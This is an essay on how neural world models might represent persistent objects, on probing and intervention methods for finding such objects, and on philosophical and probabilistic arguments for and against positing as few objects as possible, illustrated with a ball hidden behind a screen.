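# How learned world models divide the world into objects, and whether they should posit as few as possible

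## What it means for a learned model to contain objects

A world model is the internal state and rules a system uses to represent its surroundings and predict how they change. Psychologists have long attributed such models to people and animals, and machine-learning researchers now look for them inside neural networks. A world model may divide what it represents into separate things that last through time, or it may track only features, such as red in one place, an edge in another, and movement to the right. The difference shows when a red ball rolls behind a screen and a moment later a red ball rolls out on the far side.

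An adult who sees a red ball roll behind a screen and a red ball roll out the other side will usually report one ball, which went behind the screen and came out again. That report makes claims about how many things there are, whether the later ball is the earlier one, and what kind of thing it is. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If a second red ball was waiting behind the screen, and the first ball hit it and stopped while the second rolled on, the visible part of the scene could look exactly the same, but there would be two balls, and the one that came out would not be the one that went in. People can also be sure that something is still the same thing without having settled on what kind of thing it is. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) repeats a well-known example from psychology, in which onlookers in a film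 take the thing in the sky for a bird, then a plane, then Superman, but refer to the same thing throughout. It also describes the "tunnel effect", in which an object passes behind something and reappears in another colour, or even as another sort of thing, and viewers may still see a single object.

In philosophy, individuation means dividing what exists at one time into distinct objects that can be counted. Persistence means that an object at one time is the same object as one at a later time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, from qualitative identity, which is sharing properties. Two balls from the same mould can be exactly alike but are still two balls. An object can also change and remain the same object, like the pan in the encyclopedia's *Identity Over Time*, which is cold at one time and hot at another.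 Likeness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for sameness over time, which makes it hard to judge persistence from appearances alone.

The kind of a thing affects both how we count it and whether it stays the same thing over time. A sortal is a term for a kind, such as "cup", that supplies a rule for what counts as one of them and as the same one later. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants’ Metaphysics*, ask how many things there are in a pack of cards. Fifty-two cards, four suits and billions of molecules are all correct answers, and only a sortal picks one of them. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly remains the same animal but not the same caterpillar. A car in a crusher follows an unbroken path through space, yet at some point there is no longer a car. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the general form of a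 rule for sameness: for any x and y of kind φ, x is the same φ as y if and only if x and y stand in the relation R_φ, where R differs from kind to kind. For sets, R is having the same members, but for balls R is much harder to write down.

Xu and Carey acknowledge that many philosophers deny that the bare word "object" is a sortal, but they claim that "bounded physical object" works as one in adult thought. Its rules are that one object cannot be in two places at once, that two objects cannot fill the same place at once, and that objects move on continuous paths. This matters for machine learning because a researcher who asks whether a network represents "the objects" in a video is asking a definite question only if a general rule of that sort is available, or if a more specific kind is understood.

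### Why correct expectations are not enough

Xu and Carey tested infants on scenes like the one with the ball, building on earlier work by Spelke and Kestenbaum. In one scene, two screens stand apart. An object comes out at the far left and goes back, then an identical object comes out at the far right and goes back, and nothing crosses the gap. Four-month-olds in the earlier study looked longer when the screens were removed to reveal a single object, and Xu and Carey found that ten-month-olds also treat the broken path as a sign of two objects. When there was only one screen and a different toy came out on each side (a rabbit, then a cup), ten-month-olds did not treat the difference as a sign of two objects, but twelve-month-olds did.

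One control condition matters more here than the main result. When an object did cross the gap, the infants in the earlier study did not reliably expect either one object or two. Xu and Carey note that the infants were, strictly speaking, right, because a continuous path fits any number of objects behind the screens. They describe a single object as the simplest assumption, but the evidence also permits others.

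They also caution that surprise does not prove a baby has represented two things. A baby who sees a rabbit go in and a ball come out may be startled just because a rabbit-shaped thing has turned ball-shaped. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, go much further and argue that infants in such tasks may have no expectations about numbers of objects, only about patterns of features. They point out that even the arrangement with two identical toys contains featural information, since the edges of two screens look different from the edges of one. In their tally, predictions from features alone match infants' behaviour in five of six types of experiment, and they explain the sixth by the infants' lack of experience with that kind of change. To show that prediction without objects is possible, they cite neural networks that predict the next frames of a video without,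 on their account, representing individual things.

Developmental psychologists can debate whether that is right for infants. For machines, it is fairly clear that correctly predicting a red ball at the far edge of the screen is not enough to show that a network represents the ball as an object. Establishing that requires examining the network's internal representations.

### When a network has a world model

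What to look for in a world model depends on what the term means, and researchers use it loosely. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that no definition is generally accepted, and that the label now covers both planners that forecast the results of actions and video generators with no explicit notion of an action. *Beyond World Models* (2025) distinguishes producing plausible video from tracking the states of a world internally.

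In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer criteria that an experimenter can test. They deliberately consider more than performance, because a lookup table could predict every next board in noughts and crosses, yet it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game.

Their set-up begins with a world W and an observation function α, such as a camera, which turns a state of the world into input data X. A network computes an output Y from X. Cut the network at some middle layer, and the computation falls into two steps: f₁ takes the input to the activations at that layer (the numbers its units take on for that input), and f₂ takes those activations, Z, to the output. Now let M be some simplified state of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, M might be the robot's place on a floor plan. The layer contains the world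 model M if there is a simplifying function φ and a reading function g such that, for every state w of the world,

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

The equality means that simplifying the real room directly gives the same floor plan as photographing the room, running the first half of the network on the photo, and reading the plan off the activations. In practice it holds only approximately. Both φ and g must also come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear functions for g. Otherwise one could pick any g, define M as its output, and find a "world model" in every network.

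Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some facts about the world, so finding such a map inside a language model does not show that the network learned it. In a simple animation of the ball, its position while visible may be just as easy to read from the pixels. They call a world model *emergent* only if no equally simple function could read it from the output. If engineers train a network to report how many balls are present, a count found near its last layer is not emergent, because it can be read just as easily from the output.

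The criteria concern only states, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions on those states to later work. A network could therefore meet the criteria without any rules for what happens next, but the hidden ball example requires such rules as well as a state.

### What turns a state into objects

The definition does not require M to contain objects. M could be a weather map, with a pressure for every place and no individual things. For the ball scene, M could be a grid that records how red each place is or a list with one entry that gives the ball's colour, position and speed, and both can be accurate. Peters and Kriegeskorte draw a similar contrast in human vision between "stuff", which the visual system summarises by its overall statistics, and "things", which it picks out one by one. Psychologists call the mind's record of such a thing an object file. People can maintain only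 a few of these files at once, perhaps three or four for moving objects and up to eight if the objects move slowly.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, work out what a network would need to contain a list of objects. First, it must represent which features belong to the same object, which is called binding. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear. All four are active both for a red apple with a green pear and for a green apple with a red pear, so the activations don't distinguish the two pictures. The network has to keep each object's properties together and separate from those of other objects, even in combinations it has never encountered.

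The parts also need a common format. A network with unrelated sets of units for balls on the left and balls on the right could keep the two apart, but it could not easily compare them, and what it learned about one would not carry over to the other. With a shared format, what it learns about rolling applies to any ball in any scene.

Finally, each part has to follow its object through time, so that new information goes to the right record and the record survives while the object is out of sight. Greff and colleagues note that visible properties alone are not enough for this, and give the extreme example of a prince who turns into a frog. A network can meet the other requirements without meeting this one. If it keeps one record for each place in the image, it has separate parts in a common format, but when the ball rolls from one place to the next, its properties pass to a different record,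 and nothing links the two records to the same ball. Some engineers instead give a network a limited set of vectors called slots, each meant to represent one object wherever it goes.

### Reading activations and changing them

To find out which of these a trained network has, researchers mostly use probes. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, trained to predict some property, such as the position of the ball, from the network's activations. It serves as g in the definition above. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, notes that high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but it may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. Li and colleagues give an abstract example in which one half of the activations contains the world model and the rest of the network reads only the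 other half.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, rather than by reading out what the model has already learned. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019 for language models. They assign each word a random label, train the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and subtract its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real task. A small difference suggests that the probe can learn almost any labels it is given.

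Researchers can test whether the network uses the information through an intervention, in which they change an activation and observe the effect on the output. Li and colleagues recount a classic case, in which a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews had a single unit that tracked the reviewer's mood. When the researchers held the unit at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. Another network, trained on moves in the board game Othello, held a readable state of the board, and editing that state changed its predicted moves accordingly. Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* when some aspect of the output follows from it in this way. It need not determine the whole output; the mood unit, for example, controlled whether a review was positive or negative but did not determine each character.

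Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how far evidence from probes and evidence from interventions can diverge in a network that counts. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and carries a vector for each patch, called a token, from layer to layer. Another token gathers information from the whole image and supplies the answer. The images held one to ten black shapes, and the network learned to count them without error on both training and test images. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from a token at a shape's location more than 90% of the time, but replacing that token with the corresponding one from an image with a different total did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the total poorly, but swapping the token of a shape present in both images could change the answer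 from one to two.

The second result is more telling for the search for objects, because the token at the shape's exact position also carried information about the rest of the image, so it was not a record of that shape alone. When Huang and Chang took a shape's token from an image with three shapes and put it into a version where only that shape remained, the network's answer rose from one to two but never reached three, so the token did not carry an exact count either. The images were artificial and all the results come from one trained network, so these effects may well appear at different layers in other networks or with other images.

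An intervention on the ball scene would provide stronger evidence than a probe, but it would not show that the network represents the ball as the same object throughout. Suppose a researcher finds the hidden ball's position in the activations and shifts it to the right, and the network now predicts an earlier exit. This shows that the network was using the position. But a state that encoded only "a round red patch is due at the right-hand edge" would pass the same test, without encoding whether that patch is the ball that went in.

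### What should fix the objects

Interventions can at best show which objects a model has, not which ones it ought to have. In the ball scene, the visible evidence doesn't settle that question either, because it is consistent with either one ball or two. There are four main views on what should settle it instead.

The most direct view is that a model should posit the fewest individual things that fit its observations, and a probability calculation for the ball scene can be made to support this. A rival view is that the description should be as short as possible, however many objects that requires. Its length is the number of bits needed to state the model and then to state the data using the model.

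Others hold that structure in the world determines what the objects are, because some pieces of matter hold together and move together whether or not anyone models them. On this view, a model with one ball where there are two is wrong, however simple it is. Peters and Kriegeskorte write in a similar spirit that vision carves a scene "at its physical joints", and they endorse a rough test for what an object is, which is to "grab some and pull" and see what comes with your hand.

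The remaining view is that the question "is it the same object?" has no answer until someone specifies a kind or a model, just as the question of whether the caterpillar was "the same" had no answer until someone specified "the same animal". Greff and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the notion of an object as dependent on context and task, and as hard to formalise even for a tree, a hole or a river.

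## The case for positing as few objects as possible

Someone who reports one ball behind the screen, when two would fit the observations just as well, seems to follow the rule of not positing more things than the observations require. Philosophers call this quantitative parsimony. Its better-known relative, qualitative parsimony, is a preference for fewer kinds of thing. The philosopher David Lewis, who coined both terms, saw value only in qualitative parsimony. Later defences of quantitative parsimony start from Nolan's *Quantitative Parsimony* (1997), which claims that if two theories are equally good in every other respect, we should prefer the one with fewer things of each kind. Nolan doesn't claim that this preference ever outweighs other considerations, and he leaves open whether it derives from some deeper virtue.

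### Neutrinos and atoms

Nolan argues from the history of science. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists found that in the beta decay of some radioactive nuclei, the emitted electron carried away less energy than the nucleus lost. Half a unit of spin, which physicists also took to be conserved, was missing too. Pauli suggested that an undetected neutral particle left with the electron, and Fermi developed this into a theory of the neutrino. One neutrino per decay accounts for the missing energy and spin, but so do two that each carry half, or seventeen million that each carry a tiny share. Pauli and Fermi gave the larger numbers no serious thought. If the number of particles were irrelevant, Nolan argues, they should have stayed agnostic about it, but it seems odd to fault them for settling on one.

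Nolan shows that a ban on idle entities, those that explain nothing, would not remove the extra neutrinos. In the theory with seventeen million neutrinos, each one carries part of the missing energy, so removing any one would make the total wrong. Similarly, if a world model represents a single ball as two half-balls, each accounts for half of the red patch. Neither half is idle, so only a rule about the number of objects would count against the split.

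Nolan's other case is Avogadro's work on gases. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam. Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, so each oxygen molecule had to supply two molecules of water and therefore contain at least two atoms. Any even number would have fitted the measurements, and Avogadro chose two. Ampère later proposed four on geometrical grounds, and Nolan accepts that such a reason, if sound, would justify the larger number.

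Both cases raise the question of what to count. A mathematician who believes that numbers exist already accepts infinitely many things, so a few million neutrinos would not change the total. Nolan therefore counts within each kind. In a later paper with the same main title as his, *Quantitative Parsimony*, Jansson and Tallant find even this too coarse. If there are infinitely many decays, one neutrino per decay and two per decay add up to the same infinite number. A universe that ended sooner would also contain fewer neutrinos, yet nobody thinks that this makes an early end more likely. So Jansson and Tallant compare only rival explanations of the same observation, given the same background knowledge. For the ball scene, that means counting only the balls needed to explain what came out from behind the screen.

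### Why a smaller number might be better supported

Nolan admits that what physicists did is only weak evidence of what they ought to have done. Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, offers a reason for positing fewer particles. One neutrino of spin 1/2 and ten neutrinos of spin 1/20 would both explain the missing half unit of spin. But if particles of spin 1/20 existed, we would expect some experiments to find 1/20 or 9/20 of a unit missing, and none had. A physicist who posits ten neutrinos therefore has to add a law that they only ever leave in groups of ten, which makes the theory more complicated and itself needs explaining. Positing one neutrino is better because it also explains why no experiment found those other amounts missing: there are no particles of spin 1/20.

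Baker limits this argument to objects that are alike, are of a new kind, and make contributions that have a fixed size and simply add up. The fixed size matters because the missing energy varied continuously from decay to decay. Baker concedes that if only energy had been missing, there might have been no rational ground for positing only one neutrino. The objects must be of a new kind because, if physicists had already accepted particles of both spins, the small ones would exist either way, and the preference for one large particle over ten small ones would have been much weaker.

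That last condition limits how far the argument applies to world models. A second ball behind the screen belongs to a kind everyone already accepts, so its absence elsewhere needs no explanation. Baker himself is unsure what could justify preferring fewer objects in such a case.

Jansson and Tallant try to extend the argument to more cases with two ideas from probability theory. The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before the evidence comes in, and its likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a hypothesis with fewer objects entails the evidence, while a rival with more objects does not and has no higher prior. The rival then has the lower likelihood. Its defender can add an assumption that makes it entail the evidence, but the rival is then a conjunction of the original hypothesis and the assumption, and its prior is generally lower than that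 of either part.

Jansson and Tallant's argument covers a case that Baker's leaves out. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and astronomers looked for one unseen planet, later named Neptune, to explain it. Two unseen planets could have had the same effect, but only if their masses and orbits happened to combine to match the pull of one. Baker's argument doesn't apply here, because planets differ from one another and their pulls can cancel out. For Jansson and Tallant, this coincidence is the extra assumption that lowers the probability of two planets.

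Jansson and Tallant's argument can be worked out numerically in Avogadro's case. If hydrogen and oxygen molecules have two atoms each, and water has twice as much hydrogen as oxygen, there are two possible outcomes: two volumes of H₂O or one volume of H₄O₂. With four atoms each, there are three: four volumes of H₂O, two of H₄O₂ or one of H₈O₄. If the outcomes within each hypothesis are equally probable, the observed two volumes had a probability of 1/2 on the first hypothesis and 1/3 on the second. With equal priors, the two-atom hypothesis then has a probability of 60%, against 40% for the four-atom hypothesis. This modest lead depends on the assumption that the outcomes are equally probable, which Jansson and Tallant call plausible given what chemists assumed at the time but do not offer as a general rule.

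They also limit the conclusion to comparisons of one object with a particular larger number, such as two or three, but not with "more than one". A single object can be more probable than any other particular number and still be less probable than all the larger numbers together.

### One ball or two

The same reasoning applies to the ball and the screen. Suppose there are ten equally common colours, and that an observer who sees the same ball twice reads it as the same colour 95% of the time. A red ball goes in, and a red ball comes out. If it is the same ball, the chance of a match is 0.95. If a second ball was waiting and came out instead, its colour is independent of the first, so the chance of a match is 0.10. With equal priors, the probability of one ball is

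0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.905.

Now suppose that a green ball comes out. If it is the same ball, the observer has misread a colour, and the 5% chance of an error is spread over nine wrong colours, which gives green about 0.0056. If it is a different ball, green has its usual chance of 0.10. The probability of one ball is then

0.0056 / (0.0056 + 0.10) = 0.053.

Neither calculation favours fewer objects in advance, since both hypotheses started with equal probability. The match favours one ball by a factor of 9.5 because a second ball could have been any of ten colours and would have been red only by luck. The two-ball hypothesis would predict the match just as well with the added assumption that the second ball is also read as red, but that assumption has only a one-in-ten chance of being true. Jansson and Tallant describe this trade-off between likelihood and prior.

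The prior expresses a preference for fewer objects. If it makes one ball twice as probable as two, the figures change as follows.

| What comes out | Factor from the evidence, for one ball | One ball, equal priors | One ball, prior odds of 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same colour | 9.5 | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| One particular other colour | 1/18 | 0.053 | 0.10 |

The preference for fewer objects changes both figures, but not enough to reverse either conclusion. An observer who saw a red ball go in and a green one come out would need prior odds of more than 18 to 1 in favor of one ball to keep believing there was only one.

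The prior matters more when the evidence is weaker. With two colours instead of ten, a match raises the probability that there is one ball from 0.50 to only about 0.66. If every ball is red, a match provides no evidence, and the probability stays where the observer's prior put it. Colour is evidence about whether the ball that came out is the one that went in, but not about whether a third ball stayed behind the screen throughout, because a ball that never appears doesn't change the likelihood of a match under either hypothesis. Only the prior can rule out such a ball, so a preference for fewer objects matters most in this case.

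### Inferring the number from the data

The calculation allowed for only two hypotheses. In most scenes, nobody knows in advance how many objects there are or which observations are of the same one. Statisticians call this problem identity uncertainty. BLOG, which Milch and colleagues presented in 2005, is a way to build probabilistic models that can leave the number of objects open. In *Object discovery and identification*, Kemp, Jern and Xu (2009) built a small model in the same style and compared it with people's judgements.

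Their model describes how an urn of balls produces a series of draws. The urn holds n balls, up to a limit of 1,000, and the prior probability of each n is proportional to 1/n. One ball is therefore twice as probable as two, the same odds as in the table's last column. Some of the balls are white and the rest grey, with every split equally probable. Each ball is drawn at random and put back, and the observer sees its colour without error. To infer the number of balls from a series of draws, the model calculates how probable those draws would be from each possible urn and weights the result by that urn's prior probability.

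In the first experiment, 12 adults watched a robotic arm on a computer screen draw balls from an urn. Every ball had a serial number that showed only under ultraviolet light, and the arm held some balls under the light before returning them. The adults rated whether the next ball would be the first one again, whether it would be one they had never seen, and how many balls the urn held. Those who kept seeing the same ball grew more confident that it would come up again and judged the total to be low. When the balls were different each time, participants grew more confident that the next would be new and judged the total to be high, so they inferred balls they had never seen.

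The model's equations show how much of this is due to the prior. After five draws of the same ball, an urn of one ball is 32 times as probable as an urn of two. A factor of 16 comes from the draws, since the last four draws from an urn of two would all match the first only one time in 16. The preference for fewer balls adds only a factor of 2. After five draws of five different balls, the smallest number that fits is five, but an urn of five would give five different balls less than 4% of the time, while an urn of thirteen would do so about 42% of the time. Even with a prior that favours small numbers, thirteen is about four times as probable as five. A rule of positing the fewest objects that fit would give the wrong answer here, and the participants didn't follow it.

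The second experiment, with the same 12 people, tested whether unidentified balls could affect their estimates of how many balls an urn held. In one condition, all four white draws were the same ball, and the serial numbers of the four grey draws were hidden. Since grey was drawn as often as white, this suggests one ball of each color, or about two in total. Another condition had three times as many grey draws, which suggests more grey balls. Participants' estimates rose as the model predicted, although it did not get the exact peak right.

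The third experiment put notepads and eggs in the urn. Two groups of 20 adults saw eight draws of eggs that all looked the same size. The notepads drawn alongside them suggested to one group that there were about four eggs, and to the other that the same egg had come up every time. Four eggs of one size are better evidence that the species lays eggs of that size than one egg seen eight times. As this would predict, the group led to believe in a single egg accepted a somewhat wider range of sizes for the species, but the difference was only marginally significant.

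One result is evidence against assuming that people share the model's prior preference for fewer balls. In three conditions of the first experiment that gave little information, the model's probabilities fell as the number of balls rose, but most participants gave every number from one to "more than 12" the same rating. Kemp and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a general wish to express uncertainty. Even so, these participants showed no sign of preferring fewer balls in the cases where such a preference would have had the most influence.

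### Whether the number itself does any work

One objection is that the smaller number of objects is never the real reason for preferring an explanation. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose view Baker discusses, holds that whether parsimony is legitimate depends on facts about the subject being studied. Kemp and colleagues give an example that illustrates this, though they use it for another purpose. In one photograph, Alice sits by a statue and eats a sandwich. In another, Bob sits by an identical-looking statue and eats an identical-looking sandwich. Most people will conclude that there was one statue and two sandwiches. Choosing the fewest objects would give one of each, but people treat the two cases differently because of what they know about statues and sandwiches.

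Baker replies that the background assumptions in the neutrino case do not by themselves favour any number of neutrinos. Those assumptions are that spin is conserved, that each neutrino has a fixed amount of it, and that nobody had already posited undetectable particles with so little spin. Assumptions that play the same role will be found in any subject where similar objects add up to a single effect. Jansson and Tallant concede more to Sober. They agree that background knowledge determines whether an extra object needs an extra assumption, but they think a general rule still holds, which is to prefer the smaller number whenever the larger one requires such an assumption.

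These replies explain why the same habit works in physics, chemistry and astronomy, but they don't show that having fewer objects is itself a reason to prefer a theory. Baker says explicitly that the theory with fewer objects is better because other things are not equal. Other things are not equal in the sandwich case either, but there the theory with fewer objects needs the extra assumption that a single sandwich survived Alice's lunch and reached Bob intact.

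Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, raises a harder objection to the probabilistic defences. Those defences give the same prior to a simple theory that can be true in one way and a complex theory that can be true in many. Each version of the complex theory then gets only a small share of its prior, so the simple theory becomes more probable once the evidence rules out all but one of those versions. Kelly objects that one could just as well give equal priors to all the particular versions, counting the simple theory as one. In the ball scene there would then be eleven possibilities with equal priors: one ball, or a second ball in any of ten colours. After a match, the probability of one ball would be 0.49 instead of 0.905. The evidence is the same in both calculations, and the difference comes entirely from which possibilities the observer chose to give equal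 priors.

For balls and screens, the prior need not be arbitrary. An observer who has looked behind many screens can estimate how often a second ball is hidden there and use that estimate as the prior. But this doesn't justify a general preference for fewer objects. An observer without such experience still has to choose a prior, and Kelly's complaint applies to anyone who claims that probability theory alone justifies initially assuming one ball.

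### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly's own defence of parsimony uses no priors. He imagines a device that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. An observer must say what the final number will be, with no indication of how many particles will come or by when. A cautious observer always answers with the number seen so far. After two particles and a long silence, she says "two". She must give that answer eventually, because otherwise she would never be right if no more particles came. If a third appears, she changes her answer to "three". She changes her mind at most once for each particle.

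Another observer who has seen two particles might say "three" because he expects one more. If no third particle appears, he must eventually go back to "two", or he will be permanently wrong if the device has finished. If a third particle then appears, he has to say "three" again. He has made one reversal that the cautious observer avoided, and from then on he can be forced into every reversal that she can. Kelly compares him to a lost driver who ignores a resident's directions to the motorway and has to turn back before he can start home. The resident can give good directions without knowing where the driver lives.

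Kelly (2007) proves a general version in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*. Kelly judges methods by how many wrong answers they give, how many answers they retract and how late the retractions come, comparing the worst cases among worlds with the same number of effects still to appear. Among methods that are certain to reach the truth eventually, a method does as well as any other on this measure if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it never gives an answer more complex than the evidence requires, though it may decline to answer. Second, once it gives the simplest answer, it keeps that answer for as long as it remains the simplest.

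The theorem concerns only worst cases. The observer who guessed "three" may be lucky and avoid a retraction. Kelly also shows that the advantage need not hold on average. Suppose the question is whether any particle will ever appear, and the chance that one will is 70%. Someone who starts with "yes" and gives up only after a very long wait will retract about 0.3 times on average, while the cautious observer, who starts with "no", will retract 0.7 times. The cautious policy can do better on average than every such rival only if "no" has a prior probability of at least one half, which is the kind of assumption Kelly wanted to avoid.

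Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that a promise of fewer reversals gives no grounds for confidence in the simpler theory's claims about the world. This matters for a world model, whose purpose is to predict. A robot about to reach behind the screen needs to know how probable a second ball is, and knowing that it will revise its opinion as few times as possible does not help. After five draws of five different balls from Kemp's urn, Kelly's rule gives the answer five, which is efficient by his measure but probably false. A commenter on the online post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* raises a similar worry about a device that has emitted a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. Most people would expect another in ten seconds, but Kelly's principle does not predict one.

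The argument is also harder to apply to objects that come and go. Kelly's observer knows that each detection is a new particle. In the ball scene, one ball is visible on the left and later one on the right, and the dispute is over whether the observer has seen one ball or two. A rule that counts only balls in view at the same time would still give an answer of one after a red ball went behind the screen and a green one came out. If the two balls never appear together and nobody lifts the screen, later observations may never correct a mistake. Fitzpatrick points out that Kelly's argument offers no way to choose between theories that no possible data could distinguish, because no method is then guaranteed to reach the truth.

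## The case for shortening the description instead of the list of objects

Counting objects and counting laws can favor different models, most clearly when no possible data could distinguish the models. Suppose a spaceship flies away from Earth at nine tenths of the speed of light. If the universe keeps expanding as cosmologists expect, the ship will one day be too far away for any signal from it to reach us. A model in which it vanishes at that moment predicts the same observations as a model in which it flies on, and contains far fewer things. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this example in his essay *Decoherence is Simple*. He argues that the model with fewer things is more complicated because it needs an extra law that makes things vanish once their signals can no longer reach us. The ordinary laws of physics already imply that the ship flies on.

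The same goes for a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Deleting it shortens the list of objects but adds an exception to the rule that balls go on existing. On this view, a model's simplicity depends on its laws and kinds of object, and any further objects that a simple law implies add little or no complexity.

### Kinds, numbers and what is fundamental

David Lewis held an early version of this view, preferring hypotheses that posit fewer kinds of things but not those that merely posit fewer things. In 1973 he called qualitative parsimony, which concerns the number of kinds, "good in a philosophical or empirical hypothesis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*). He needed the distinction because he believed in countless other possible worlds, each as real as ours. His readers already believed in one world, so he was asking them to accept more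 things of a familiar kind. By the same standard, a hypothesis can add a second ball behind the screen without becoming less parsimonious, but not a ghost, which would be a new kind of thing.

Lewis's rule depends on how we divide the world into kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a new particle made of familiar smaller particles belongs to a new kind, and whether a new subspecies of spider should count as heavily as a new form of matter. The rule doesn't answer either question.

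The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer distinguishes fundamental entities, which depend on nothing else, from derivative ones, such as tables and squirrels. He would replace Ockham's razor with a rule he calls the Laser, under which a theory should posit no more fundamental entities than it needs but may posit any number of derivative ones. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra recount his main example in *The Razor and the Laser*. Esther has a successful theory with 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers that all 100 are made of ten types of string. His theory includes everything in hers plus the strings, so hers is better if every entity counts. Schaffer thinks Feng's theory is obviously better.

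Baron and Tallant, in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity* (2018), agree that Feng's theory is better but deny that this supports the Laser. Feng's theory is also deeper and more unified, and those advantages can outweigh the disadvantage of some extra entities. In the 1950s, biologists wanted to know why Madeira shared 40% of its native species with mainland North Africa, across 400 miles of ocean. Most believed that animals and plants had occasionally crossed by chance. Croizat proposed that the land itself had moved, and his critics objected to the new kinds of thing this required, such as tectonic plates. Plates are not fundamental, so the critics could not have used the Laser to object to them. Baron and Tallant make the same point about the number of entities, using Avogadro's two-atom molecules, since atoms are not fundamental either.

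The plates are an awkward example for Baron and Tallant, because later evidence favoured Croizat. The episode shows that scientists do count derivative things, but in this case doing so misled them. Schaffer also has a reply about numbers, which is that a biologist has no qualms about positing one more squirrel. When positing a derivative thing does seem objectionable, he says, the objection is to the fundamental things it would require.

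Probability theory gives some support to each side. If one claim entails another, the two together are as probable as the first alone. A theory whose fundamental entities guarantee the existence of a thousand others therefore loses no probability by including them. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra offer a related argument for the Laser, but they limit it to derivative entities that help to explain something. They argue that superfluous derivative entities still make a theory less acceptable. *Why Ockham's Razor should be preferred to the Laser* objects that it is hard to explain why the two sorts of entity should be treated differently.

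Schaffer's rule settles less about the ball scene than it first seems to. It implies that a model which already includes all the particles in a ball can add the ball without becoming less parsimonious. But a second ball would bring a second set of particles, which do count against the model if we count individual fundamental things. Schaffer also considers a compromise in which derivative entities count against a theory, but less than fundamental ones do. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra ask how anyone would then choose between a theory with ten fundamental and five derivative entities and a theory with two fundamental and a hundred derivative entities. To answer them, the compromise would have to specify how much less a derivative entity counts.

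### Measuring simplicity in bits

Description length supplies a common unit. If M is a model and D is the data, the total length of a two-part code is

L(M) + L(D | M).

The total description length is the length of the model, written for instance as a computer program, plus the length of the data for someone who already has the model. Yudkowsky illustrates the trade-off between the two with a rock rolling down a hill. "The woman down the street is a witch; she did it" is a short explanation in English, but it saves nothing because the listener still needs to hear every position of the rock. Galileo's law of motion takes longer to state, but it shortens the description of thousands of rolling rocks.

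Lengths and probabilities are closely related. An efficient code gives an event of probability p a codeword of about −log₂ p bits, so an event with a chance of one in eight takes three bits. That makes L(D | M) equal to −log₂ P(D | M). Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory, assigned probabilities to the models as well. His prior gives a program of length L the probability 2^−L, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. This restriction keeps the sum of all the probabilities at or below one. The prior times the likelihood, which Bayes's rule uses to rank hypotheses, is then related to the two-part code by

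−log₂ [2^−L(M) × P(D | M)] = L(M) + L(D | M).

The model with the shortest total description is the most probable under Solomonoff's prior, and each extra bit halves a model's probability. Solomonoff's full method averages the predictions of all programs, weighted by these probabilities, rather than selecting one program. Short programs that predict precisely contribute the most to the average.

Yudkowsky justifies the penalty by noting that a story becomes less probable as it gains details. Adding ten yes-or-no details splits one story into 1,024 more specific ones, which share its probability. But the penalty is finite, so evidence can overcome it. Suppose the program for a coin that always lands heads is 10 bits longer than the program for a fair coin. The fair-coin program needs one bit of data to specify each flip, while the always-heads program needs none. After four heads in a row,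 the fair coin still has the shorter total description, but after twenty, the always-heads coin's is shorter by ten bits.

Measuring the length of the description also removes the need to decide how much different kinds of objects should count. A new spider and a new form of matter each add as many bits as it takes to describe them.

### When another object costs bits

A program's length does not depend on how much memory it uses when it runs. A gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms, but a program that simulates them needs only one copy of the laws that govern them. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a theory that has 6 × 10²³ separate laws, which would take an unimaginable amount of evidence to support. He applies Occam's razor to the number of lines of code rather than the number of simulated objects.

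He then corrects the slogan by counting against a theory only "the entities it must mention explicitly". Someone might try to explain a remarkable billiards shot knowing only how the balls were laid out and which ones went in. An explanation with ten specific collisions between ten specific balls has more details that could be wrong than an explanation with five, even though both use the same laws. By contrast, explaining a thermometer reading of 22 °C does not require specifying where each air molecule is. Nearly every arrangement of molecules at that temperature gives the same reading, so the model can average over them all.

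An extra object therefore adds bits to the description when accurate predictions require stating that it exists or specifying its initial state, but not when the laws and the facts already stated imply it. An object's exact state, even if unknown, adds no bits if the predictions don't depend on it.

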